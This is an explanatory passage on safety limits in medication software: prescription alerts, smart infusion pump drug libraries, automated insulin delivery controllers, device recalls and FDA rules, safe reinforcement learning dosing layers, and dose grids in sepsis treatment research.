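A specialist eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses prescribing software with three levels of limit. The software flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, counted how many of them the hospital never issued. The lowest level is a reminder that the doctor can ignore, and it stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions it flagged. The middle level requires the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason, and it stopped 54.2%. The mandatory level is supposed to block the prescription until the doctor revises it. It stopped 96.9%, but 106 prescriptions still got through.

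The hospital chose which problems went to which level, so these figures are not an experiment on the strength of limits. It kept refusal for under 3% of flagged prescriptions, presumably the clearest cases. Responses also varied by type of problem: doctors accepted 68% of warnings about dose or frequency but only 1.7% of warnings about the reason for using the drug. Still, a gap between 1% and 54% is hard to explain by case mix alone. Typing a reason takes little effort, but having to do it seems to be enough to make many doctors reconsider.

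Human review had a limited effect. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the doctor's written reason, and they had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went ahead. Pharmacists saw about 1% of flagged prescriptions and disapproved of 220. Doctors rejected the disapproval in 60 of those cases, and the hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions.

The main reason not to use refusal everywhere is that it can harm or endanger patients for whom the refused order is the lesser risk, as a randomized trial of a near-hard stop showed. Warfarin, a blood thinner, interacts dangerously with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF case. The near-hard stop cut the odds that a doctor would prescribe the two together by 88%, according to the AHRQ review, while an ordinary soft alert in another trial had no effect. But the researchers ended the trial early. Bell and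 colleagues report that some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others had their warfarin stopped by accident.

Hard stops work better when the doctor can satisfy them. Some chemotherapy can reactivate hepatitis B, so one hospital system refused chemotherapy orders until the patient had been tested for it. Screening rose from 40.2% to 99.3%, and severe flare-ups of liver disease fell. The doctor can clear this stop by ordering the test, and the patient still gets the treatment.

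### The drug library in a smart pump

An infusion pump moves fluid at a set number of millilitres per hour, and it has no sensor for what is in the bag. A smart pump adds a drug library, which is a file of drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. The nurse selects a drug, enters the dose and the patient's weight, and the pump calculates the rate:

$$\text{rate (mL/h)} = \frac{\text{dose (µg/kg/min)} \times \text{weight (kg)} \times 60}{\text{concentration (µg/mL)}}$$

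A pump's dose limits cannot detect a bag of the wrong strength. For a 70 kg patient prescribed noradrenaline (norepinephrine) at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a pump set for a bag with 16 micrograms per millilitre runs at 26.25 mL per hour. If the bag is twice as strong, the patient gets 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute while the display still shows 0.1. Drug libraries therefore limit concentration too, often by offering only one or two standard strengths of each drug. *The Effect of Standard Concentration Infusions on Medication Errors* concludes that standard strengths may reduce errors in children and newborns, but it draws on very few studies, all of them small.

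Hospitals divide a pump's drug library into profiles, one for each care area, because a rate that is routine in intensive care may be alarming on a maternity ward. If a nurse leaves a pump in the wrong profile, the pump applies the wrong limits. Within a profile, each drug can have a soft and a hard limit. Many pumps also warn when someone changes the running rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

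A nurse can bypass all of these limits by switching the pump to basic mode and entering a rate in millilitres per hour without using the drug library. The pump then has no record of which drug it is delivering, so it cannot check the dose against any limit. Pumps need some such mode for emergencies and for drugs that are not in the library.

### What the pumps recorded

The largest recent count comes from *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) by Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter. In their data from 2014 to 2020, staff at 90 institutions programmed 13.7 million infusions, about 96% of them through the drug library. For every 100 library infusions, the pumps produced 33 alerts: 2.5 from hard limits, 10.6 from soft limits and 20.3 from large changes in rate. Staff overrode 93% of the soft-limit alerts and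 98% of the rate-change alerts.

Hard limits made up under a tenth of the alerts but 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", meaning alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump. There was about one good catch for every 34.5 infusions. This rate depends partly on the definition, because every hard-limit alert counts as a catch, whether the nurse corrected a typing error or switched to basic mode and gave the dose anyway. Souza and colleagues also acknowledge that the data don't show whether the original setting would have hurt anyone. The number of errors prevented is therefore unknown, and the rate is better read as a count of interruptions that had some effect.

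Institutions where use of the library was above the recommended 95% had about the same override rates as those below it, so high use did not mean better limits.

Staff used the drug library much less at a hospital in Bogotá. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions there from 2023, in the first year of the hospital's monitoring platform. Staff used the library for 66% of them and basic mode for the other 34%. Basic mode records the rate but not the drug name, so a simulator trained on these pump records would lack the drug name for about a third of infusions.

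Among the infusions that did use the library, the pumps logged 5,589 hard-limit blocks, or about 24 per 100 infusions. That is almost ten times the rate in the Baxter data. Many of the blocks may be repeated attempts at the same dose, and limits in a new library often need adjusting. The Bogotá figures are more useful than most because they include the limits themselves and the doses people tried to give:

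| Drug | Hard limit | Blocked attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline | 0.8 µg/kg/min | 0.9 to 280 µg/kg/min |
| Fentanyl | 500 µg/h | 550 to 1,200 µg/h |
| Midazolam | 15 mg/h | up to 200 mg/h |

### Where to set the limit

The noradrenaline row contains two different kinds of event. An entry of 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute, 350 times the limit, was a mistake, probably a lost decimal point or a rate typed in the dose field. An entry of 0.9, just above the limit, may well have been deliberate, because doctors do go that high for patients whose blood pressure is collapsing. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues count blocking either kind as harm prevented, but blocking the second may have delayed a treatment.

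The same problem is worse with midazolam. Its limit of 15 mg per hour suits sedation, but neurologists may give up to about 2 mg/kg per hour, or 140 mg per hour for a 70 kg patient, to treat seizures that other drugs have failed to stop. A nurse with such an order can't run it through this library. Her quickest option is basic mode, which leaves the patient on the highest dose in the unit with no dose limit.

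Raising the limits lets ordinary errors through. Suppose a patient should get 0.05 of noradrenaline and a nurse enters 0.5. The pump will deliver this tenfold overdose because it is below the hard limit of 0.8. A soft limit at 0.4 would trigger a warning, as would an alert for large rate changes if the infusion were already running, but staff override more than nine in ten of these alerts.

Hospitals can ease this conflict with more specific entries. A library can list midazolam twice, for sedation and for seizures, with a much higher limit on the seizure entry and perhaps a requirement that two people confirm it. Each limit can then be closer to the doses those patients need. However, this makes the menu longer and introduces a new kind of error, because a nurse in a hurry can pick the seizure entry for a patient who only needs sedation. Ordering software can select the limit automatically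 from the diagnosis on record, if that diagnosis is right. PSNet's primer recommends tailoring alerts to the patient in this way and interrupting doctors only for severe ones.

Connecting the ordering system to the pump removes another source of error, because the order's drug, dose and rate go straight to the pump and the nurse confirms them instead of typing them in. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, found five studies of such connections, which reported fewer errors of some types, more use of the library and fewer overrides of high-risk alerts. All five compared a hospital before and after the change with no control group, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias as serious in every one. A connection might well prevent a misreading like the one in the phenytoin case. However, a wrong order like the one at UCSF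 would still reach the pump, and faster, so the library's limits would have to catch it.

### Who maintains the limits

In a hospital that does this well, a group of pharmacists, doctors and specialist nurses agrees on the concentrations and limits for each care area, then reviews the alert logs and adjusts them. Ordering rules more often come from outside the hospital. Researchers built many of the early American systems inside their own hospitals and tuned them to local patients. After 2009, federal payments pushed hospitals to adopt certified record systems quickly, and most alert rules now come from commercial vendors and fit local practice less closely, according to the AHRQ review. PSNet notes that vendors may be liable if they remove a warning and a patient comes to harm, but not for an alert that is merely annoying, which gives them a reason to keep bad alerts.

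A wrong rule affects every patient it covers and can go unnoticed. In Shanghai, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a steroid nose spray, until pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April 2024. The next month it flagged 3,022. Either the old rule had been missing thousands of wrong doses, or the new one was too strict. Over the year the hospital did not issue 85% of the flagged mometasone prescriptions, which suggests that doctors mostly agreed with the new rule, though revising a prescription is also easier than disputing the flag. Tang and colleagues highlight dosing for paired organs, where "one spray" could mean one in each nostril or one in total. A similar ambiguity about units caused the overdose at UCSF.

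A correction to a pump library also has to reach every pump. Hospitals usually send new versions over the wireless network, and many pumps install them only between infusions or after a restart, so two pumps on the same ward can have different limits. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues list outdated libraries and unclear responsibility for managing them among the common obstacles. If a shortage forces the pharmacy to supply noradrenaline at 32 micrograms per millilitre and a pump still lists only 16, the nurse can choose the old entry, which gives the patient twice the displayed dose, or use basic mode and work out the rate herself.

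## Automated insulin delivery

Unlike a hospital pump, which checks a dose that a person has chosen, an automated insulin delivery system also chooses the dose and adjusts it every few minutes without anyone's approval. People with type 1 diabetes wear these systems at home, including while they sleep. Their bodies make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it as a drug. If they get too little, their glucose rises, and within hours their blood can become dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, a glucose level below 70 mg/dL, and a severe episode can lead to seizures or death.

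An automated insulin delivery system is a loop of three parts. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, usually every five minutes. A controller, a program on the pump or a phone, predicts future glucose and calculates a dose. The pump delivers that dose under the skin, and later sensor readings show its effect. Basal insulin is a slow background flow, while a bolus is a larger dose given all at once, to cover a meal or bring down high glucose. The US company Tandem Diabetes Care sells a controller called Control-IQ+. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it raises, lowers or suspends the basal flow based on sensor readings and predicted glucose, and it can add correction boluses. Users still have to enter meals into the system.

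Automated insulin delivery is the clearest everyday example of software dosing a drug within enforced limits. Like the ultrasound robot, the system gets frequent readings and has nearly sole control of what it limits, but its actions take effect much more slowly. Insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. The pump can't remove insulin, so if it has delivered too much, the controller can only stop delivering more.

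### Limits on the dose

The simplest limits are a maximum basal rate and a maximum bolus. The user or a clinician sets both, and the pump will not exceed them. The limits have to suit the person, because a small child may need less insulin in a day than an adult takes with one meal.

Another limit suspends the basal flow when the controller predicts low glucose. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and has dropped by 10 at each of the last three five-minute readings, at that rate it will reach 70 in 15 minutes and 40 in half an hour. A pump that suspends at 70 would keep delivering insulin for another 15 minutes, while a predictive one would stop now. FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin. The agency cleared Medtronic's predictive version in February 2026 (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

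Neither limit prevents several reasonable doses too close together. For that, the system tracks insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still active. A bolus calculator subtracts it from any new correction:

$$\text{correction dose} = \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{\text{correction factor}} - \text{insulin on board}$$

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose. If her glucose is 250 mg/dL, her target is 110 and her correction factor is 50, she needs (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units. If 2 units are still active from an earlier bolus, the calculator subtracts them and allows 0.8. Without the subtraction she would have 4.8 units active, enough to lower her glucose by 240, to 10 mg/dL, which could kill her.

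The pump calculates those 2 units, rather than measuring them, from its own delivery log and an assumption about how long insulin lasts. Suppose she took 4 units two hours ago. If insulin fades evenly over four hours, half of it is left. Real pumps use a curve, but the principle is the same. If the assumed duration were three hours, the estimate would be 1.3 units and the calculator would allow 1.5 more, whereas at five hours the estimate would be 2.4 units and it would allow only 0.4. The log would not include an injection from an insulin pen.

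Limiting insulin on board therefore limits drug exposure, and the limit depends on an estimate of how fast the drug stops working, much as the infusion limits for propofol do. Relying on an estimate is tolerable for insulin because a bad one will show up in the next few glucose readings, often early enough to correct part of the error.

How strict these limits are also depends on who requests the dose. When a user requests a bolus, the subtraction is usually a soft limit, so if the calculator suggests 0.8 units, she can change it to 3. The maximum bolus remains a hard limit.

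A controller also needs a safe way to continue when it stops receiving readings. Insulet's Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an FDA summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics. In that mode, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. Switching off completely would be worse, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

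### A simulator made of equations

Developers usually test a controller on simulated patients before real ones, but the standard simulator is not a learned one. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator from physiological equations. They describe how a meal passes through the stomach and gut, how insulin moves from the skin into the blood, and how glucose responds. In very simplified form, the glucose part is

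$$\text{rate of change of glucose} = \text{liver output} + \text{meal absorption} - \text{tissue uptake} - \text{loss in urine}$$

In this simulator's equations, insulin reduces the liver's glucose output and increases glucose uptake by the tissues, so more insulin lowers glucose. This rules out the wrong-direction errors that Zhang and colleagues found in learned forecasters, but the simulated effect can still be too large or too small for a particular person.

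A virtual patient is one set of values for the equations' parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how the developers drew these values from distributions for people with type 1 diabetes to create 300 patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also simulated glucose sensor and pump errors so that controllers would be tested with imperfect readings and delivery.

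Developers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people. The simulator's output agreed with measurements from people, and in 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. One argument for the change is that a handful of dogs or pigs can't represent the difference between a teenager who needs 80 units a day and a toddler who needs eight. The simulator can also run 24 hours of closed-loop control for one patient in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so simulating a day for all 300 patients takes less than ten minutes.

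The same review cautions that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people. The simulator is better at exposing unstable controllers and testing extreme situations than at predicting how well a good controller will do. The FDA's decision therefore replaced the animal trials but not human trials.

*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, a given meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. People's response to insulin varies over the day, and many have a rise in glucose before they wake, known as the dawn phenomenon. The 2017 version added both, along with more types of insulin and a model of sensor error. These additions do not cover exercise or illness, which can also change how much insulin a person needs.

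Studies don't always use the newest version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version that assumes no daily change in insulin sensitivity, and acknowledges that this limits its tests over several meals. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a controller based partly on reinforcement learning on 20 of the 30 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation of the UVA/Padova simulator. It cites the FDA's approval of the UVA/Padova simulator as a sign of reliability, but a controller that does well in simulation has only passed the equivalent of animal testing.

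### Results in people

The main trial of Control-IQ, the predecessor of Control-IQ+, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to six months with either the automated system or a pump and glucose sensor without closed-loop control. The usual measure in such trials is time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, or by about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. The Control-IQ group also spent less time in hypoglycaemia than the control group, and everyone completed the trial.

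Pooled results suggest that most of the benefit comes from less time with high glucose. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomized trials and found that time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher with Control-IQ. Daytime hypoglycaemia fell by only 0.22 points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.50 to an increase of 0.06. The system therefore lowered glucose without increasing hypoglycaemia, which is difficult for people with type 1 diabetes to do by taking more insulin themselves.

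Results in everyday use were similar to those in the trials. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analysed more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points and remained higher throughout the year. About 1% of their readings were below 70 mg/dL. The analysis included only people who had used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it leaves out those who gave up on it. The trials tested the system as a whole, so they can't show how much any one limit contributed to the result.

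### Learned controllers with a safety layer

Researchers can run the same controller with and without its limits in simulation. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) did this for controllers that learn a dosing policy by trial and error, comparing eight learning methods designed to respect safety constraints. Each policy was trained on one virtual patient and then treated nine new ones with the same type of diabetes for a simulated week. The policies recommended boluses and meals, while the basal rate stayed fixed.

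Seven of the eight methods kept the training patient's glucose in range more than 80% of the time. With new patients, time in range for those seven fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The training had penalised unsafe glucose levels, but the policies had learned which doses were safe for one patient, and other patients respond differently.

Kwon and colleagues then put two kinds of safety layer between the policy and the patient. The rule-based layer overrides the policy at fixed thresholds for current glucose and insulin on board. The predictive layer forecasts glucose under each of the policy's preferred options, using a learned simulator that adapts to each patient's recent history. It penalises options that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. The results below are for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and two of the learning methods, CPO and PPO-Lag. Lows are readings under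 70 mg/dL and highs are over 180 mg/dL.

| Policy and safety layer | Time in range | Frequency of lows | Frequency of highs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no layer | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no layer | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

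The rule-based layer prevented the most lows with all eight methods, but it caused rebound highs. When it blocked insulin, glucose climbed. A large correction could then overshoot and cause another low, which the layer treated by recommending food, and glucose swung up again.

Which layer is better depends on how much worse a low is than a high. A severe low can kill someone overnight, whereas most damage from high glucose builds up over years. On a risk index that weights lows more heavily, the predictive layer still did better with every method (3.2 against 6.0 for CPO; lower is safer). But with CPO it left three times as many lows as the rules did, and even the rules left more than the roughly 1% that Control-IQ users recorded. These controllers don't look ready to replace the commercial one, although a week with nine simulated patients can't be compared fairly with a year of data from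 thousands of real ones.

Some of the remaining lows may come from a gap in the predictive layer's protection between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Below 60, the layer blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates, whatever the forecast. At 80 and above, it checks the forecasts. In between, it does neither and leaves the decision to the policy, even though a patient at 65 is already hypoglycaemic. Kwon and colleagues left this gap because they found that small forecasting errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

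The predictive check is also a soft limit. It adds a penalty $M$ to each risky option's score, which multiplies the option's probability by $e^{M}$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if a policy gives a risky and a safe bolus equal chances, an illustrative penalty of $-5$ lowers the chance of the risky bolus from 50% to about 0.7%. If the policy chose at random with these probabilities at all 288 five-minute steps in a day, it would still pick the risky bolus about twice.

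Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter setup. Suppose the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time. If the layer permits only doses whose forecast stays at or above 80 mg/dL, then real glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL with at least 95% probability over the forecast period. The proof assumes that the layer blocks all other doses and that the forecaster is this reliable for the individual patient. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

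The predictive layer can't make up for a bad policy. One method, PCPO, kept new type 1 patients' glucose in range only 34.6% of the time, and adding the layer raised this to 34.9%. The layer adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already proposes, so it helps little when those actions are poor.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) uses a stricter design, in which an action gate reduces or rejects insulin doses that could lead to hypoglycaemia. The gate applies a safety margin based on the forecaster's past errors. For example, if 95% of earlier forecasts were no more than 18 mg/dL too high, the gate could subtract 18 mg/dL from each new forecast before checking it. In the UVA/Padova simulator, the risk of hypoglycaemia was over 60% lower than with other learned and model-based controllers. That figure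 compares complete controllers, so the gate may account for only part of the difference.

### Failures that pass every limit

These limits depend on a correct glucose reading, correct user entries, and the logged insulin having reached the body. Recalls show what happens when one of these conditions isn't met.

Suppose the sensor in the earlier example reads 250 mg/dL when the true level is 150, and no insulin is on board. The calculator allows 2.8 units, an ordinary dose that would take her down to 10 mg/dL. Predictive suspension relies on the same sensor, so it will also react late.

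Errors in the other direction lead to too little insulin, which a maximum dose can't prevent. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings that were too low. By 14 November 2025, the company had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to an FDA alert. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* gives a later count of 860 injuries and seven deaths. The FDA warned that people might eat too much or skip insulin because of the low readings. A controller receiving the same readings would also withhold insulin.

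Software can also cause dosing errors when the sensor is accurate. A version of the software for two Tandem pump models miscalculated the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data if the level just before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 85 pumps of one model, the Mobi. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and continue with their programmed basal rates.

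Entry errors can also get past dose limits, as in the UCSF overdose. The Omnipod 5 app for Android phones ignored a decimal point if it was the first character in a bolus entry, so ".2" became a request for 2 units and ".20" could become 20. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* reports two injuries and no deaths among 28,919 affected devices. A maximum bolus of 10 units would have blocked the 20-unit request but not the 2-unit one, which was still ten times the intended dose. The last check was a confirmation screen that showed the wrong dose, which a user expecting the right one could overlook.

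A wrong meal entry can cause an insulin overdose even when the software works correctly. Suppose the woman in the example takes one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. She enters 60 grams, gets 6 units, and then eats only 20 grams. She has 4 units too many, enough to lower her glucose by 200 mg/dL. The controller will suspend her basal insulin as her glucose falls, but at a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, two hours of suspension offset only 2 of the 4 units, so she has to eat something to make up for the rest.

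If the tube to the body is blocked, the pump logs insulin that the body never receives. The calculator counts it as insulin on board and holds back further doses while glucose rises. Pumps therefore stop and sound an alarm when they detect a blockage, but this safeguard can itself cause harm because stopping insulin is safe for only a short time. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that detected blockages where none existed. Each false alarm suspended insulin until the user acknowledged it and restarted delivery. The news report *FDA* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October.

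### The US rules

The FDA created a device class for these controllers in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ, and published the requirements in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). "Interoperable" means a controller can work with sensors and pumps from different manufacturers. Companies can bring a later controller to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an authorised one and meets the same requirements.

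Much of the rule concerns what engineers of learned simulators would call the action interface, though it sets no maximum dose. A controller may take glucose readings only from sensors that meet a separate FDA standard, *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), and may send commands only to pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The manufacturer must specify how well these devices have to perform and show that treatment stays safe when the connection drops or data fall outside the expected bounds. The system must store every command with the pump's confirmation, as well as alarms, malfunctions and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

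The label must name the compatible drugs and, where appropriate, their concentrations. Like a hospital pump, an insulin pump can't detect a drug of the wrong strength. The manufacturer also needs clinical data from the device's intended users. Without evidence that the device is safe for children, the label must rule out its use in children.

When the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delays in delivering insulin could still occur, as MobiHealthNews reported.

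FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is broader, covering any device that measures a patient's condition and adjusts treatment automatically, including systems for anaesthesia and blood pressure. Its nonbinding recommendations include a minimum and maximum dose, a cap on how fast the dose can change, and a cap on the total over time. That total should include any drug the body has not yet responded to, which extends the idea of insulin on board to other drugs. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how the device keeps to the drug's label, for example its maximum rate and cumulative amount.

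Several of the recommendations concern timing. If a dosing rule comes from a study in which staff adjusted an infusion hourly, a controller that applies it every minute is giving a different treatment, and the manufacturer should examine the effects of adjusting more often. Fallback modes must allow enough time for a person to respond. The device should also warn the user if it runs at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target.

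The FDA also warns that automatic control can hide a patient's deterioration by compensating for it. Suppose a controller holds a patient's blood pressure at 65 mmHg by tripling the vasopressor dose over an afternoon. Because the pressure doesn't fall, no pressure alarm sounds, and nobody notices that the patient is getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

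The guidance's only specific recommendation on machine learning is that manufacturers describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. It otherwise advises companies to discuss their design and test plan with the FDA. It gives a company that wants to sell a controller like those of Kwon and colleagues no standard for how reliable a learned forecaster must be before a safety layer can depend on it.

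## The AI Clinician's 25 treatment options for sepsis

The AI Clinician, published by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues in 2018, is the best-known learned policy for sepsis. Every four hours it chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, whereas an insulin controller adjusts one drug every few minutes. Much of the later research has kept this format. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps.

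In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and organs may not get enough blood. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and give fluid through a vein to refill the circulation. If the pressure stays low, they add a vasopressor, usually norepinephrine. Fluid and vasopressors can both do harm. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, cite evidence that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, which can collect in the lungs. High vasopressor doses are associated with more heart problems and more deaths, though the sickest patients also get the highest doses. Doctors have no agreed rule for when to give either treatment or how much to give, so researchers tried to learn one from patient records.

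### From hospital records to a grid

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used data on 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and recorded the total fluid and highest vasopressor dose in each window. Windows in which a patient received none of a treatment went into bin 0 for that treatment. They split the non-zero doses of each treatment at the quartiles, so that bins 1 to 4 each held a quarter of them. Combining the five fluid bins with the five vasopressor bins gives 25 options.

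A neural network then estimated the value of each option from 47 measurements of the patient's condition, and the policy picked the option with the highest value. The only reward came at the end of the stay, +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues estimated from past records that the policy could cut hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7%. The AI Clinician describes patients more coarsely, assigning each to one of 750 states every four hours, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023).

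Quartile edges shift with the patients in the dataset, so some later studies fix the edges at clinically meaningful doses instead. Sun and Tang use the following, converted here to a four-hour window:

| Bin | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
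| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

Liu and colleagues based their bin edges on past doses from the same database, but their edges are very different from those in the table. They divided fluid volumes into fifths, and their top bin starts just above 960 mL. A patient who got 1.5 litres is therefore in their top fluid bin but in the second-highest bin in the table. Their top vasopressor bin starts at a score of 20, which for norepinephrine alone is 0.2 µg/kg/min, less than half the 0.45 in the table. If a policy recommends "the highest dose", the range of doses it recommends depends on which grid it uses.

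### What the grid leaves out

The top bins have no upper bound. Two litres and eight litres of fluid in four hours both count as "2,000 or more". If the pump in Bogotá had delivered the 280 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline that it blocked, the dose would have gone into the same bin as 0.45, unless someone had removed it as an outlier. Sun and Tang needed an upper limit for the top fluid bin to convert actions between window lengths. They used the 95th percentile of the doses in their training data, which is not evidence that the volume is safe.

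The same objection applies to every quantile edge. By construction, a quarter of the non-zero doses fall in the top bin, however cautious the hospital was. If its doctors habitually gave too much fluid, the edges would be higher. SepsisAgent's percentile levels share this weakness. Later studies added separate rules against unsafe doses.

The grid also merges different vasopressors by converting their doses to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. On a common conversion, 0.04 units of vasopressin per minute counts as 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. A patient on 0.3 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine alone is therefore in the same bin as one on 0.2 µg/kg/min plus 0.04 units of vasopressin per minute, although the two drugs act on different receptors and have different side effects. For fluids, Raghu and colleagues adjusted the volume for tonicity (roughly, how concentrated the fluid's salts are),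 but the option doesn't specify the type of fluid or the rate, both of which NICE requires in a prescription.

Even inside a bin with two firm edges, the treatments can have little in common. Here are two invented ones for a 70 kg patient, using the edges in the table above:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 950 mL in the first half hour | 500 mL spread evenly over four hours |
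| Norepinephrine | 0.21 µg/kg/min for the last 10 minutes | 0.44 µg/kg/min for all four hours |
| Total norepinephrine | 147 µg | 7,392 µg |
| Grid option | fluid 2, vasopressor 3 | fluid 2, vasopressor 3 |

Treatment B contains 50 times as much norepinephrine as treatment A. Treatment A started with fluid and added the drug briefly, while B relied mainly on the drug. If the patients start in the same state, a simulator that receives only the grid option has to make the same prediction for both. A safety check also can't calculate the total amount of drug from the option, so it can't enforce a cumulative limit.

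A nurse can't give "vasopressor 3", so someone must convert the bin back into a dose, and doctors may follow that number. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour in a series of patient cases. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion shifted their prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour of fluid and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, relative to doctors who saw the same case without it. Adding a simple explanation made no clear difference. The suggestion came without upper and lower limits or a level of confidence, so the doctors couldn't tell how wide a range of past doses it covered.

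The system by Liu and colleagues has a better output format because it gives doctors a range of doses to choose from. It accepts every option whose estimated value isn't clearly below the best one, and it marks options that never appear in the records. The top of the range can still be an open-ended bin, with no maximum dose.

### Problems with four-hour windows

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal all morning and drops to 50 mmHg at 1 p.m. A nurse starts norepinephrine ten minutes later, and by 2 p.m. the pressure is back to 70. With four-hour windows, the drop, the treatment and the recovery all fall between noon and 4 p.m. If a researcher takes both the patient's state and the treatment from that window, the state includes the 70 that the drug produced. The policy then learns to choose a treatment using information the nurse couldn't have had when deciding.

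*Off by a beat* examined this misalignment in sepsis research. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the misalignment affected over 80% of the existing literature and led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states. The proposed remedy is to shift the data by one window, pairing each state with the treatment given in the next window. Sun and Tang align their data this way.

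But shifting creates a different error. In the example, the shifted record shows a patient with normal pressure getting norepinephrine, and then the pressure falling to 50 in the next window. The drop that prompted the treatment now looks like its result. A simulator trained on many such records could learn that vasopressors lower blood pressure, the same kind of reversed effect that Zhang and colleagues found in learned forecasters.

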